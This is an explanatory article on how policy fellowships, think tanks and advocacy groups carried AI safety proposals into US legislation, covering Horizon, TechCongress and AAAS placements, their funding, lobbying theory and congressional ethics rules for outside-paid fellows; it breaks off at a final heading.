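# How policy fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups carried AI safety ideas into legislation

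## Who writes a bill, and where outsiders come in

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that escape their developers' control. For most of its short history, the field consisted of researchers and a few donors. From 2022 on, people in the field reached American lawmakers in three main ways. Nonprofits paid the salaries of experts who went to work in congressional offices. Think tanks wrote studies and sometimes statutory text to go with them. Advocacy groups proposed state bills, helped draft them and campaigned for them, above all in California.

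Outsiders supplied lawmakers with ideas, text and labour long before anyone worried about AI, and much of what follows is ordinary practice. People disagree about how much difference the help on AI safety made, and whether a small circle of donors should have paid for it.

### The ideas

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the same few ideas recur.

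- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which a legal duty applies. A developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, which makes the threshold practical, but computation is only a rough stand-in for danger.
- A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing a model for severe dangers and for what it will do if it finds them. Making a company write such a plan is a much weaker demand than making the company follow it.
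- Testing before release means looking for dangerous abilities while the public still has no access to the model.
- Incident reporting is a duty to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026 that would make frontier companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*.
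- In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer checks whether it kept its commitments.
- Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report dangers.
- Licensing goes furthest: a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model.

### A bill's path through Congress

Anyone may help write a bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one. *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists agencies, states, journalists, citizens and interest groups among the sources of ideas for bills. According to the service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals*, advocacy groups both supply proposals and press for action on them.

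An outsider usually starts with a legislative assistant in the member's office, and can give that person a memo, a list of provisions or finished bill text. Sometimes the assistant is a temporary fellow whose salary comes from a nonprofit, company or university.

The congressional office then normally goes to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn a policy into statutory language. No House rule requires this, but nearly every office does it. The lawyers treat all communications as confidential. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told House appropriators that the Legislative Counsel's office had recently opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. A congressional office could use that track for a draft from an outside group.

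The introduced bill carries the member's name. A House sponsor who acts for someone else may add the words "by request", which slightly distances the member from the text, but the label is optional, so its absence doesn't show that the member's office drafted the bill. Because drafting is also confidential, outside authorship in Congress tends to become public only when someone involved talks about it.

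Once a bill has a number and a committee, its sponsor can change it only through an amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair picks the ones that get attention. The CRS's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the next stages. A committee may hold a hearing, where researchers and advocates can testify. At a markup, the meeting where members vote on changes, the chair may put forward the bill as introduced or a new draft, and members may replace the whole text. Committee staff therefore often work more closely on the final wording than staff in the original sponsor's office.

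The House considers most bills on the floor under a procedure that limits debate to forty minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most legislation unless three-fifths of senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it.

Most bills fail somewhere along this path, so people with a proposal often try to attach it to a large bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, most often the annual defence authorisation. The 2025 bill left its House committee at 1,008 pages, by Burke's account. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. A group with two pages of text and one willing member probably has a better chance of getting its proposal passed as an amendment to that bill than as a free-standing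 bill.

### State legislatures

A state bill follows much the same course, through committees and floor votes to the governor. But many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and many of their members have little staff, so a complete draft from outside is more useful there. Some groups write model legislation, which is complete bill text that any legislator can introduce.

California keeps a better public record of outside help than Congress does. The legislator who introduces a bill there is called its author, and a "sponsor" is an organisation that proposes the bill, helps write it and campaigns for it. The state's own Legislative Counsel puts proposals into legal form. Before each hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that names any sponsor and lists supporters and opponents. Advocates on both sides try to influence that analysis because members have it in front of them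 when they vote.

New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards, which gives anyone who lost an argument in the legislature another chance to change the bill.

### Why offices accept help

The usual explanation, that Congress has lost the people who once did this work, is partly true. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) puts total House staff at 8,831 in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, though these counts are approximate because they come from telephone directories. But the staff of the committees, where much of the policy expertise sits, fell by 38 percent, from 1,891 to 1,170, with most of the drop in 1995. A member's own office has stayed at about 15 people, of whom only eight or so work in Washington.

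Senate committees, by contrast, had about 4 percent more staff in 2014 than in 1977 (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) puts Congress's budget for fiscal 2026 at $7.258 billion, which is more than in 2010 after inflation, although spending fell well below the 2010 level in between. That total also pays for the Capitol Police and building upkeep, so it is a poor measure of expertise.

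The work has grown faster than the staff. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress. For the latter, Burke's office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each one introduced, and 21,484 amendments. Burke's predecessor, Ballou (2024), reported that average requests per member rose from 33 in 2017 to 58 in 2023. Congress did add attorneys to the office, from 47 in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1.

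Technical knowledge is even scarcer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. It warns that lawmakers fill the gap with one-sided outside information, some of it from organisations backed by large political donors. In October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, Irwin could find no House member who directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran was about to become the first, by hiring a fellow. In other offices, AI is one of several issues a staffer covers, and what technical knowledge they have comes mostly from committee staff.

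### What the help buys

Political scientists have long disagreed about what lobbyists get for their effort. Some treat lobbying as exchange, in which campaign money buys votes, and others as persuasion, in which information changes a legislator's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) started from the fact that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which neither view explains well.

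The exchange view, in which contributions buy votes, has other difficulties. Neither side can enforce such a deal, and the sums are oddly small. One careful study of farm-group contributions implied that a vote cost an extra $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. And many think tanks and public-interest groups have no campaign money to offer, yet congressional offices call them for help.

They argue instead that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, in which lobbyists give policy information, political intelligence and labour to allies who are short of all three. In the model, a legislator divides limited effort between one issue, A, and everything else. A budget line shows the combinations of progress the legislator can achieve with that effort, and the legislator's preferences determine which point on the line is chosen. Vote-buying and persuasion target those preferences, while a subsidy moves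 the budget line instead.

The kind of gift determines how the line moves. A simple grant pushes the whole line outward, and the legislator uses much of the gain for other issues. A matching grant grows with the legislator's own effort on A, so progress on A takes less effort relative to everything else.

Suppose an office has 100 hours a week and would spend a tenth of any total on AI. If a donor gives it 40 hours of help to use as it likes, AI work rises from 10 hours to 14, and the other 36 hours go elsewhere. Suppose the donor instead matches each hour the office spends on AI with a free hour of AI work. If the office still puts in 10 hours, AI work doubles to 20, and the donor has given 10 hours instead of 40. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to the matching grant, because a lobbyist's idea for an amendment is useless until someone in the office drops other work to pursue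 it.

On Hall and Deardorff's account, groups should concentrate on their strongest and most effective allies, such as committee leaders, while leaving opponents alone and seldom lobbying the undecided. They do expect groups to lobby for votes when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. The older views still have some support, since later research has found that groups lobby undecided legislators as well as allies, and studies of trade policy often find that contributions are associated with favourable decisions.

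None of these theories was built for fellowships, but they carry over fairly directly.

| If lobbying is mainly… | A funded fellow | A group with a draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | joins an office already interested in AI; its votes stay the same and its output on AI rises | takes the draft to a sympathetic member, ideally a committee leader, and it dies unless the office works on it |
| Exchange | goes to an undecided member, and the funder expects a favour | brings campaign money too, and members with no interest in the subject sign on |
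| Persuasion | joins an office with no settled view, which comes to share the fellow's | wins over doubters with the analysis behind the draft |

On the subsidy view, the terms of a placement matter a good deal. A fellow who does whatever the office needs is like the 40 free hours above, and adds little to AI work. A fellow who works only on AI adds far more, because even if the office moves its own staff's 10 hours to other issues, AI work still rises from 10 hours to 40.

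Two of the model's assumptions seem doubtful for AI. Hall and Deardorff assume that a legislator can easily tell what a group wants, because groups state their aims in public. That is less certain when a funder indirectly supports a fellow who has no declared position. They also assume that the two sides share a goal, though they concede that problems can arise when the sides agree on the goal but differ over the means. A member may sincerely want AI to be safe and have no opinion about a threshold of 10^26 operations. Whoever drafts the bill then chooses the number, which makes subsidy hard to distinguish from persuasion.

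Even if the subsidy theory is right, lobbying can still distort representation. Lobbyists' help lets members do more for constituents they would otherwise neglect, and groups without campaign money can provide it. But causes that can pay for this help get more of it, so "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised," as Hall and Deardorff put it.

### The money and its legal forms

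One grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, provided much of the money for the work on AI. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion by the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

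Coefficient Giving chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much additional funding could achieve. It says it began supporting AI safety in 2015 because companies that advance the technology are rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain and fall on other people (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The grantmaker has also supported the industry. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and later incubated the Horizon fellowship programme, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reported.

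Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes Open Philanthropy has funded, alongside global health and animal welfare.

US tax law limits how groups can use such money. Donors to a charity, a "501(c)(3)" in the tax code, can deduct their gifts. In return, the charity may not back or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity that opts for a fixed spending limit can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, and neither does technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing.

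An action fund, usually a 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit for its cause and do some election work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Many organisations run both a charity and an action fund, so that the charity can publish research and the fund can lobby legislators. Private foundations face the tightest rule, a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it. That is probably one reason so much philanthropic money for AI policy went into salaries, training and studies.

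## How outside-funded fellows come to work in Congress

Congress has hosted scientists as outside-funded fellows for about fifty years. In 2022 Open Philanthropy began paying for a fellowship devoted to AI and biosecurity, which a new Washington nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, soon took over.

### Horizon's founding and funding

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, trained as a political scientist, worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot kept meeting people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was usually easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that few programmes existed to help technical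 people start in policy. Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to house a trial programme because Zwetsloot had no charity to run it through.

That trial cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record of January 2022. The money went to the fellows, some of their host organisations and running costs, so it paid for a first class of fellows more than for Horizon itself, which was only just being set up. Of the 15 fellows, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress.

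Horizon's first tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows contributions of $11,937,990 and spending of $222,005 in 2022. The contributions exactly equal the sum of Horizon's largest known gift, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Nonprofit databases date the Good Ventures gift to 2023, but the matching totals mean Horizon almost certainly recorded it in 2022. Practically all of Horizon's income that year therefore came from funders connected to Moskovitz and Tuna.

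Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Horizon took in $13.1 million in 2024, spent $5.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $19.9 million, enough for nearly four years of spending at that rate. The largest 2024 gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funding profile built from tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. The filings name the institution but not the donor, so they don't show how much Horizon still depends on its original backers.

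To address worries about donors, Horizon has a written policy of refusing money for the fellowship from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. Zwetsloot described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the start. The organisation also has some protection against political criticism from the right. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another profile based on tax filings, lists Michael Kratsios, who later became President Trump's science adviser, as a board member.

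### From application to first day

Horizon opened applications for its 2027 class in the summer of 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) contains the full call. The process takes close to a year.

Applicants to Horizon choose one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. They complete written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon wants people who know a technology well and doesn't ask for policy experience. A typical fellow has a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work. Senior fellows, a level added for 2027, have about twelve years. Junior fellows are mostly students and recent graduates, and for 2027 they can go only to think tanks. That rule is stricter than past practice. Charlie Mlcek, who graduated in economics in 2025, went straight from college to the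 House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*.

Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. From January to March 2027, the new fellows train part-time and online while keeping their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. Zwetsloot has said Horizon does not pass on policy positions at any point in this process.

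Fellows then match with offices in April and May. They choose which offices to approach instead of being assigned to one, and Horizon helps with introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice. Offices interview fellows much as they would job candidates. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying as a subsidy to allies, which fits this arrangement better than persuasion does. An office with no interest in AI has little reason to interview an AI specialist, and a fellow with several offers will probably prefer a member who is already active on AI. But a fellow can also choose an office for the influence it offers, and nothing in the process would reveal that motive.

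Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin, usually in the summer. A fellow in the 2027 class gets a base salary of $130,000 for twelve months, $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. A congressional office thus receives around $150,000 worth of labour a year and provides a desk and a supervisor. Many fellows can renew for a second year.

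Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, and Horizon offered $113,000 for the 2026 class, according to the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship* on an effective altruism website. In 2023 Zwetsloot argued against paying so much that the programme would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary afterwards. The new senior level, which pays $190,000 or more, is slightly at odds with that argument, though people with twelve years' experience in AI can earn far more in industry.

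Once a fellow arrives, the host directs and supervises all of the work, and congressional ethics rules limit what the fellow may do. If Horizon's description is accurate, a member can ask a fellow to spend the year on rural broadband.

### Where fellows go, and whether they stay

The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and expected another 35 in 2026, its largest class so far, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. While the Senate's 2025 defence bill was pending, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five of Horizon's placements were in Congress.

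One likely reason for the Republican lead is demand for technical staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that technical talent is scarce everywhere in Washington "but especially on the right".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. A year earlier, its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* put the figure at 100 percent, but also counted graduate study. Neither figure shows what share stay in government, because "policy" includes think tanks and advocacy groups. A fellow who left a Senate office for an AI safety nonprofit would count the same as one who joined the State Department.

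TechCongress is an older programme that works only with Congress. Its recent notice, *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, reports that 30 of the 123 fellows it had placed, about a quarter, became full-time congressional staff. The programme's founder, Travis Moore, said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, which he blamed on tight staff budgets.

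Low retention weakens the common argument that fellowships rebuild the expertise Congress has lost. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out in 2023 that fellows typically leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. He still thinks the programmes do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. Zwetsloot largely agrees and has called fellowships too small to be a long-term solution.

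### TechCongress and the science association's AI cohort

Moore founded TechCongress in late 2015 after working as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman of California. While trying to settle Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, Moore found nobody in Congress who could answer the technical questions and ended up asking a large technology company, which made Moore deeply uncomfortable. Moore told this story to Bordelon (2023) for the Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*.

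TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 it had been an independent nonprofit for two years, took no corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Cause IQ lists a Horizon grant of $240,000 to TechCongress for fellowships, and another of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, which places technology experts in the White House and federal agencies. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have reached Congress through programmes that don't carry its name, although Horizon had other donors by then and the filings don't show which donor's money went into which grant.

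Sixteen TechCongress fellows arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation (TechCongress, 2026), then interviewed with offices and committees. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the placements of 15 people, who work on subjects from AI and export controls to energy. Both parties take fellows. Of the ten who started in January 2022, three went to Republican members, five to Democrats, one to a Senate committee and one to the House's digital service (TechCongress, *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*).

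TechCongress and Horizon look for different people. Moore told Bordelon that it was "a red flag" when a TechCongress applicant wanted to work only on AI, whereas Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of AI or biotechnology. In terms of the subsidy theory, TechCongress gives an office technical labour for whatever comes up, while the help Horizon gives favours the subjects its founders care about, even though the office formally remains in charge.

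The third programme took about two months to set up. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places more than 270 scientists and engineers a year in Congress and federal agencies, mostly with money from the government, science foundations and nonprofits. At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie told the head of AAAS that Congress was about to write AI law and that AAAS's next class of fellows would arrive too late to help. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. AAAS agreed to create a "rapid response cohort", and Mundie wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money.

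Six fellows started in the Senate that October, in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and on the Banking Committee. Five had doctorates, and two had worked for large technology firms. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35 percent of the funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Microsoft declined to comment, and the other four companies also denied any part in those decisions.

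| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS AI cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 2022 | 2016 | October 2023 |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at first; later, large gifts through donor-advised funds | Reid Hoffman at first; foundations and no companies by 2023 | five AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Recruits | specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies | technologists with broad interests | scientists and engineers to work on AI |
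| Places them in | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress | the Senate |
| Size | 35 in 2026 | 15 or 16 in 2026 | 6 |

Heinrich and Rounds, two of the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, already had fellows paid for by Open Philanthropy when the AAAS fellows arrived. Two of the Senate's most important offices on AI then each had one adviser funded partly by AI companies and another funded by a donor worried about what those companies were building. This balance arose because every programme wants to place its fellows in influential offices, and nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

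### Newer programmes and Moran's plan

Horizon and TechCongress broadened their programmes in 2025 and 2026. Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which puts experienced professionals into executive branch offices as quickly as possible. TechCongress explained in a review of its recruitment that it had piloted places for people who know about climate, space, criminal justice or digital public services.

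The Foundation for American Innovation trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship takes mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and a related network for more senior people offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These programs avoid the retention problem because participants already have government jobs. They also teach staff directly, which gives whoever chooses the speakers a good deal of influence over what busy staffers learn about AI.

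Irwin reported in October 2026 that Representative Moran was recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Nonprofits usually select and train fellows first, but in this case Moran writes the job description and chooses among the candidates without one. Moran wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security, who will work alongside the legislative staffer who already covers AI. Irwin does not report who will pay the salary, so it is unclear whether this is an alternative to outside funding or another version of it.

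Moran's committee assignments help explain the plan. Moran sits on none of the committees most involved in AI legislation, and so lacks easy access to their technical staff. Moran's seat on the House's China committee provides access to technology specialists, but that committee cannot send bills to the floor. A member in this position who wants to write AI bills needs another source of help.

### What fellows do all day

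A congressional fellow does much the same work as a legislative assistant. Fellows write memos, brief the member, prepare questions for hearings, meet lobbyists and turn rough ideas into instructions for the lawyers who draft bills. Few of these tasks leave a public record that names the fellow.

The programmes' published biographies usually give a fellow's office and a list of subjects. According to Open Philanthropy, Max Katz, a physicist who had worked for Nvidia, handled technology and energy for Heinrich in 2022 and supported the Senate AI Caucus. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist who worked on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The Washington Examiner found two slightly more specific Horizon profiles. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee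 did work "supporting export controls", and another, at the Commerce Department office that administers those controls, studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government.

Working in a congressional office is not evidence that a fellow wrote the legislation it produces. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts took a TechCongress fellow, the software developer Matthew McMillan, in January 2026. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft of nearly 270 pages on regulating frontier models, but TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists McMillan's interests as data privacy, scams and market competition.

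### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The best-known attempt to link a Horizon fellow to a particular bill concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced AI chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

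The Washington Examiner found that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow and, during that time and before the bill, had written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The letters raised concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China and its alleged exploitation of gaps in the export rules. Many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China, partly because they fear military uses of AI there, and Horizon's early money came from donors close to that movement.

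A reader might infer from these facts that the fellow helped write the bill, and perhaps that the donors got what they paid for. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had played a role and received no reply. Horizon answered that the host organisation determines a fellow's work and that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". A person close to the institute added that some fellows are sceptical of export controls, effective altruism or both.

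The Examiner reports that the fellow worked in the office when the letters went out, but does not say whether the fellow was still there when the staff drafted the bill. The fellow may have left by then, or may have written all of it.

Even if the fellow did draft the bill, the fellowship may not have caused it. Banks had pressed for a harder line on China since serving in the House, and national security hawks support chip controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. A senator with those views might well have introduced a similar bill with an ordinary staffer's help. If the subsidy theory is right, the fellow probably made the bill come sooner or work better technically, rather than changing the senator's mind. That would still be worth a donor's money.

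The bill did not become law in that form. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, campaigned against it, and in December 2025 House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final defence act.

### Evidence that fellows change what an office produces

Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors, evaluated Horizon favourably in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It interviewed several current and former fellows and others in the policy world, when Horizon had placed more than 50 people. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay in it. Such interviews are reasonable evidence about careers, although people who got a job through a programme tend to speak well of it. Founders Pledge did not examine whether offices with fellows introduced different bills, asked better questions at hearings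 or voted differently.

Horizon has made modest claims about what its fellows achieve. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot cited a fellow who had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, work unrelated to AI legislation. He expected most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", mainly that more people in government would be able to answer policymakers' questions about technology.

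Measuring the fellows' effect on legislation would be difficult but possible. Offices that seek an AI fellow are already planning to work on AI, so comparing offices with and without fellows would exaggerate the effect. A fairer comparison would be between offices that hired a Horizon fellow and offices that the same fellow turned down. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers and accept one, so some offices are turned down each year, and Horizon's staff presumably know which ones. A researcher with that list could count the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from both groups over the following two years. With only 15 or so congressional placements by late 2025, the comparison would probably detect only a large effect.

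## What the rules allow an outside-paid fellow to do

Congress bans private donors from paying for its official work but makes an exception for outside-funded fellows. Both chambers justify the exception on the ground that a fellowship educates the fellow, although congressional offices mostly want fellows for their labour.

### The House

The House forbids "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up a member's official allowance. The ban came from a commission on the House's administration, which decided that no private company or other outside party should pay for official business and recommended a "wall" between official and private money. The House adopted the rule, now Rule 24, on 2 March 1977, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), a 1990 letter that the committee reprints in its manual.

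In May 1977 a House ethics panel issued Advisory Opinion No. 6, which treats donated goods and labour the same way as donated money. Under the opinion, a company that pays an analyst to work in a member's office has in effect given the member the analyst's salary. This prevents donors from avoiding a ban on cash by lending staff instead.

The same opinion exempted fellowships and internships that mainly benefit the participant and give no undue advantage to special interest groups. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) adds that someone unconnected with the office must run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that the programme sponsors the fellow. It lets members choose their fellows, but bars members and their staff from raising money for a programme that places fellows in their own office. Representative Moran may therefore write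 the job description for an AI fellow and pick the candidate, but may not ask donors to fund the post.

The manual defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education programme whose sponsoring employer still pays their usual salary. That definition fits an engineer on loan from IBM better than a Horizon fellow, who typically leaves a job and draws a new salary from Horizon. It doesn't fit a recent graduate at all, although the manual's definition of an intern might. The exemption also covers "similar educational programs", so these placements are probably proper even though they don't closely match the definition.

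The most important limit is that an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, beyond what the fellow learns. In the manual's example, a pharmaceutical company scientist offers to spend a year with the House Science Committee while the company keeps paying the scientist's salary. The committee may accept if the scientist does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

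The example is looser than the rule because it leaves out indirect benefits. The example would presumably allow the scientist to work on a bill to fund university biology, but the rule might not, since a drug company might eventually profit from the research.

Enforcement depends almost entirely on the member. Fellows aren't House employees, so the House technically cannot enforce its rules against them, and the committee recommends that offices ask fellows to agree to behave properly. The disciplinary cases in the manual involve volunteers and informal advisers, several of them Newt Gingrich's, and none involves a fellow from an established programme. The manual also doesn't require anyone to disclose who pays a fellow.

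### The Senate

Senate Rule 38 contains a similar ban and exception. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator, who receives the free labour, decides whether it is acceptable by judging whether the programme mainly educates the fellow or mainly gets the office's work done.

The Senate bars a fellow whose funding comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Like Senate employees, fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

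Unlike the House, the Senate requires paperwork. The U.S. Senate's *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, better known as Rule 41, creates two duties:

- Anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a calendar year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. This is form 41.4, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*. The supervisor completes one part and the fellow the other. The code then applies to the fellow as it would to an employee.
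- The supervisor must report anyone who works more than four weeks on outside pay. This is form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), which gives the fellow's office, weekly hours, pay and source of pay. The supervisor files it within a week of the four-week mark, again at the end of every quarter, and once more when the fellow leaves. The public may read it.

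Well-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. The threshold for 2026 is $151,661 a year, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). Horizon's standard salary is below that and its new senior salary is well above it, so a senior fellow in a Senate office would have to disclose shares in an AI company, but an ordinary fellow would not.

### How well offices comply

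The best evidence on compliance comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan watchdog. For *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* (2016), POGO examined all 2,014 forms then on file in the Senate, the oldest from 1988. About 27 percent lacked the source of the fellow's pay and 24 percent lacked the amount. POGO's later publications give 16 and 17 percent for the same period, probably because they count only the supervisors' reports, not the fellows' agreements.

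A second audit, POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* (2018), covered 630 more forms, including 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14 percent of those reports omitted the source of pay, and about 14 percent omitted the amount.

Many offices filed nothing. POGO found this by comparing the Senate's files with the lists of former fellows that some programmes publish, including those of AAAS, the American Political Science Association and IEEE-USA, an engineers' group.

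| Programme and period | Senate fellows listed | At least one form on file | Both forms on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| AAAS, 2017–18 only | 26 | not given | 50% |
| American Political Science Association, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |
| IEEE-USA, 1974–2016 | about 40 | 24% | not given |

AAAS told POGO that its fellows attend a half-day ethics session, usually taught by staff of the two ethics committees. Fellows' ignorance is therefore not the full explanation, at least for AAAS. The fellows' supervisors have to file the reports, and turnover in Senate offices is high.

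Even a complete form can omit the original source of the money. POGO found fellows who correctly named the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies as their source of pay. They did not have to list the institute's sponsors, which included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A form could likewise correctly name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

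POGO also found fellows whose work overlapped with their sponsors' interests. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked Benjamin Reinke for helping with a large energy bill. The American Nuclear Society, a scientific association, was paying Reinke $60,000 for the year. The society had lobbied on a nuclear bill that senators then added to the energy bill, and it endorsed the combined bill. It said it kept an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows. POGO thought the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules, although the public record doesn't show which sections Reinke worked on.

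### Proposed reforms, and what has changed

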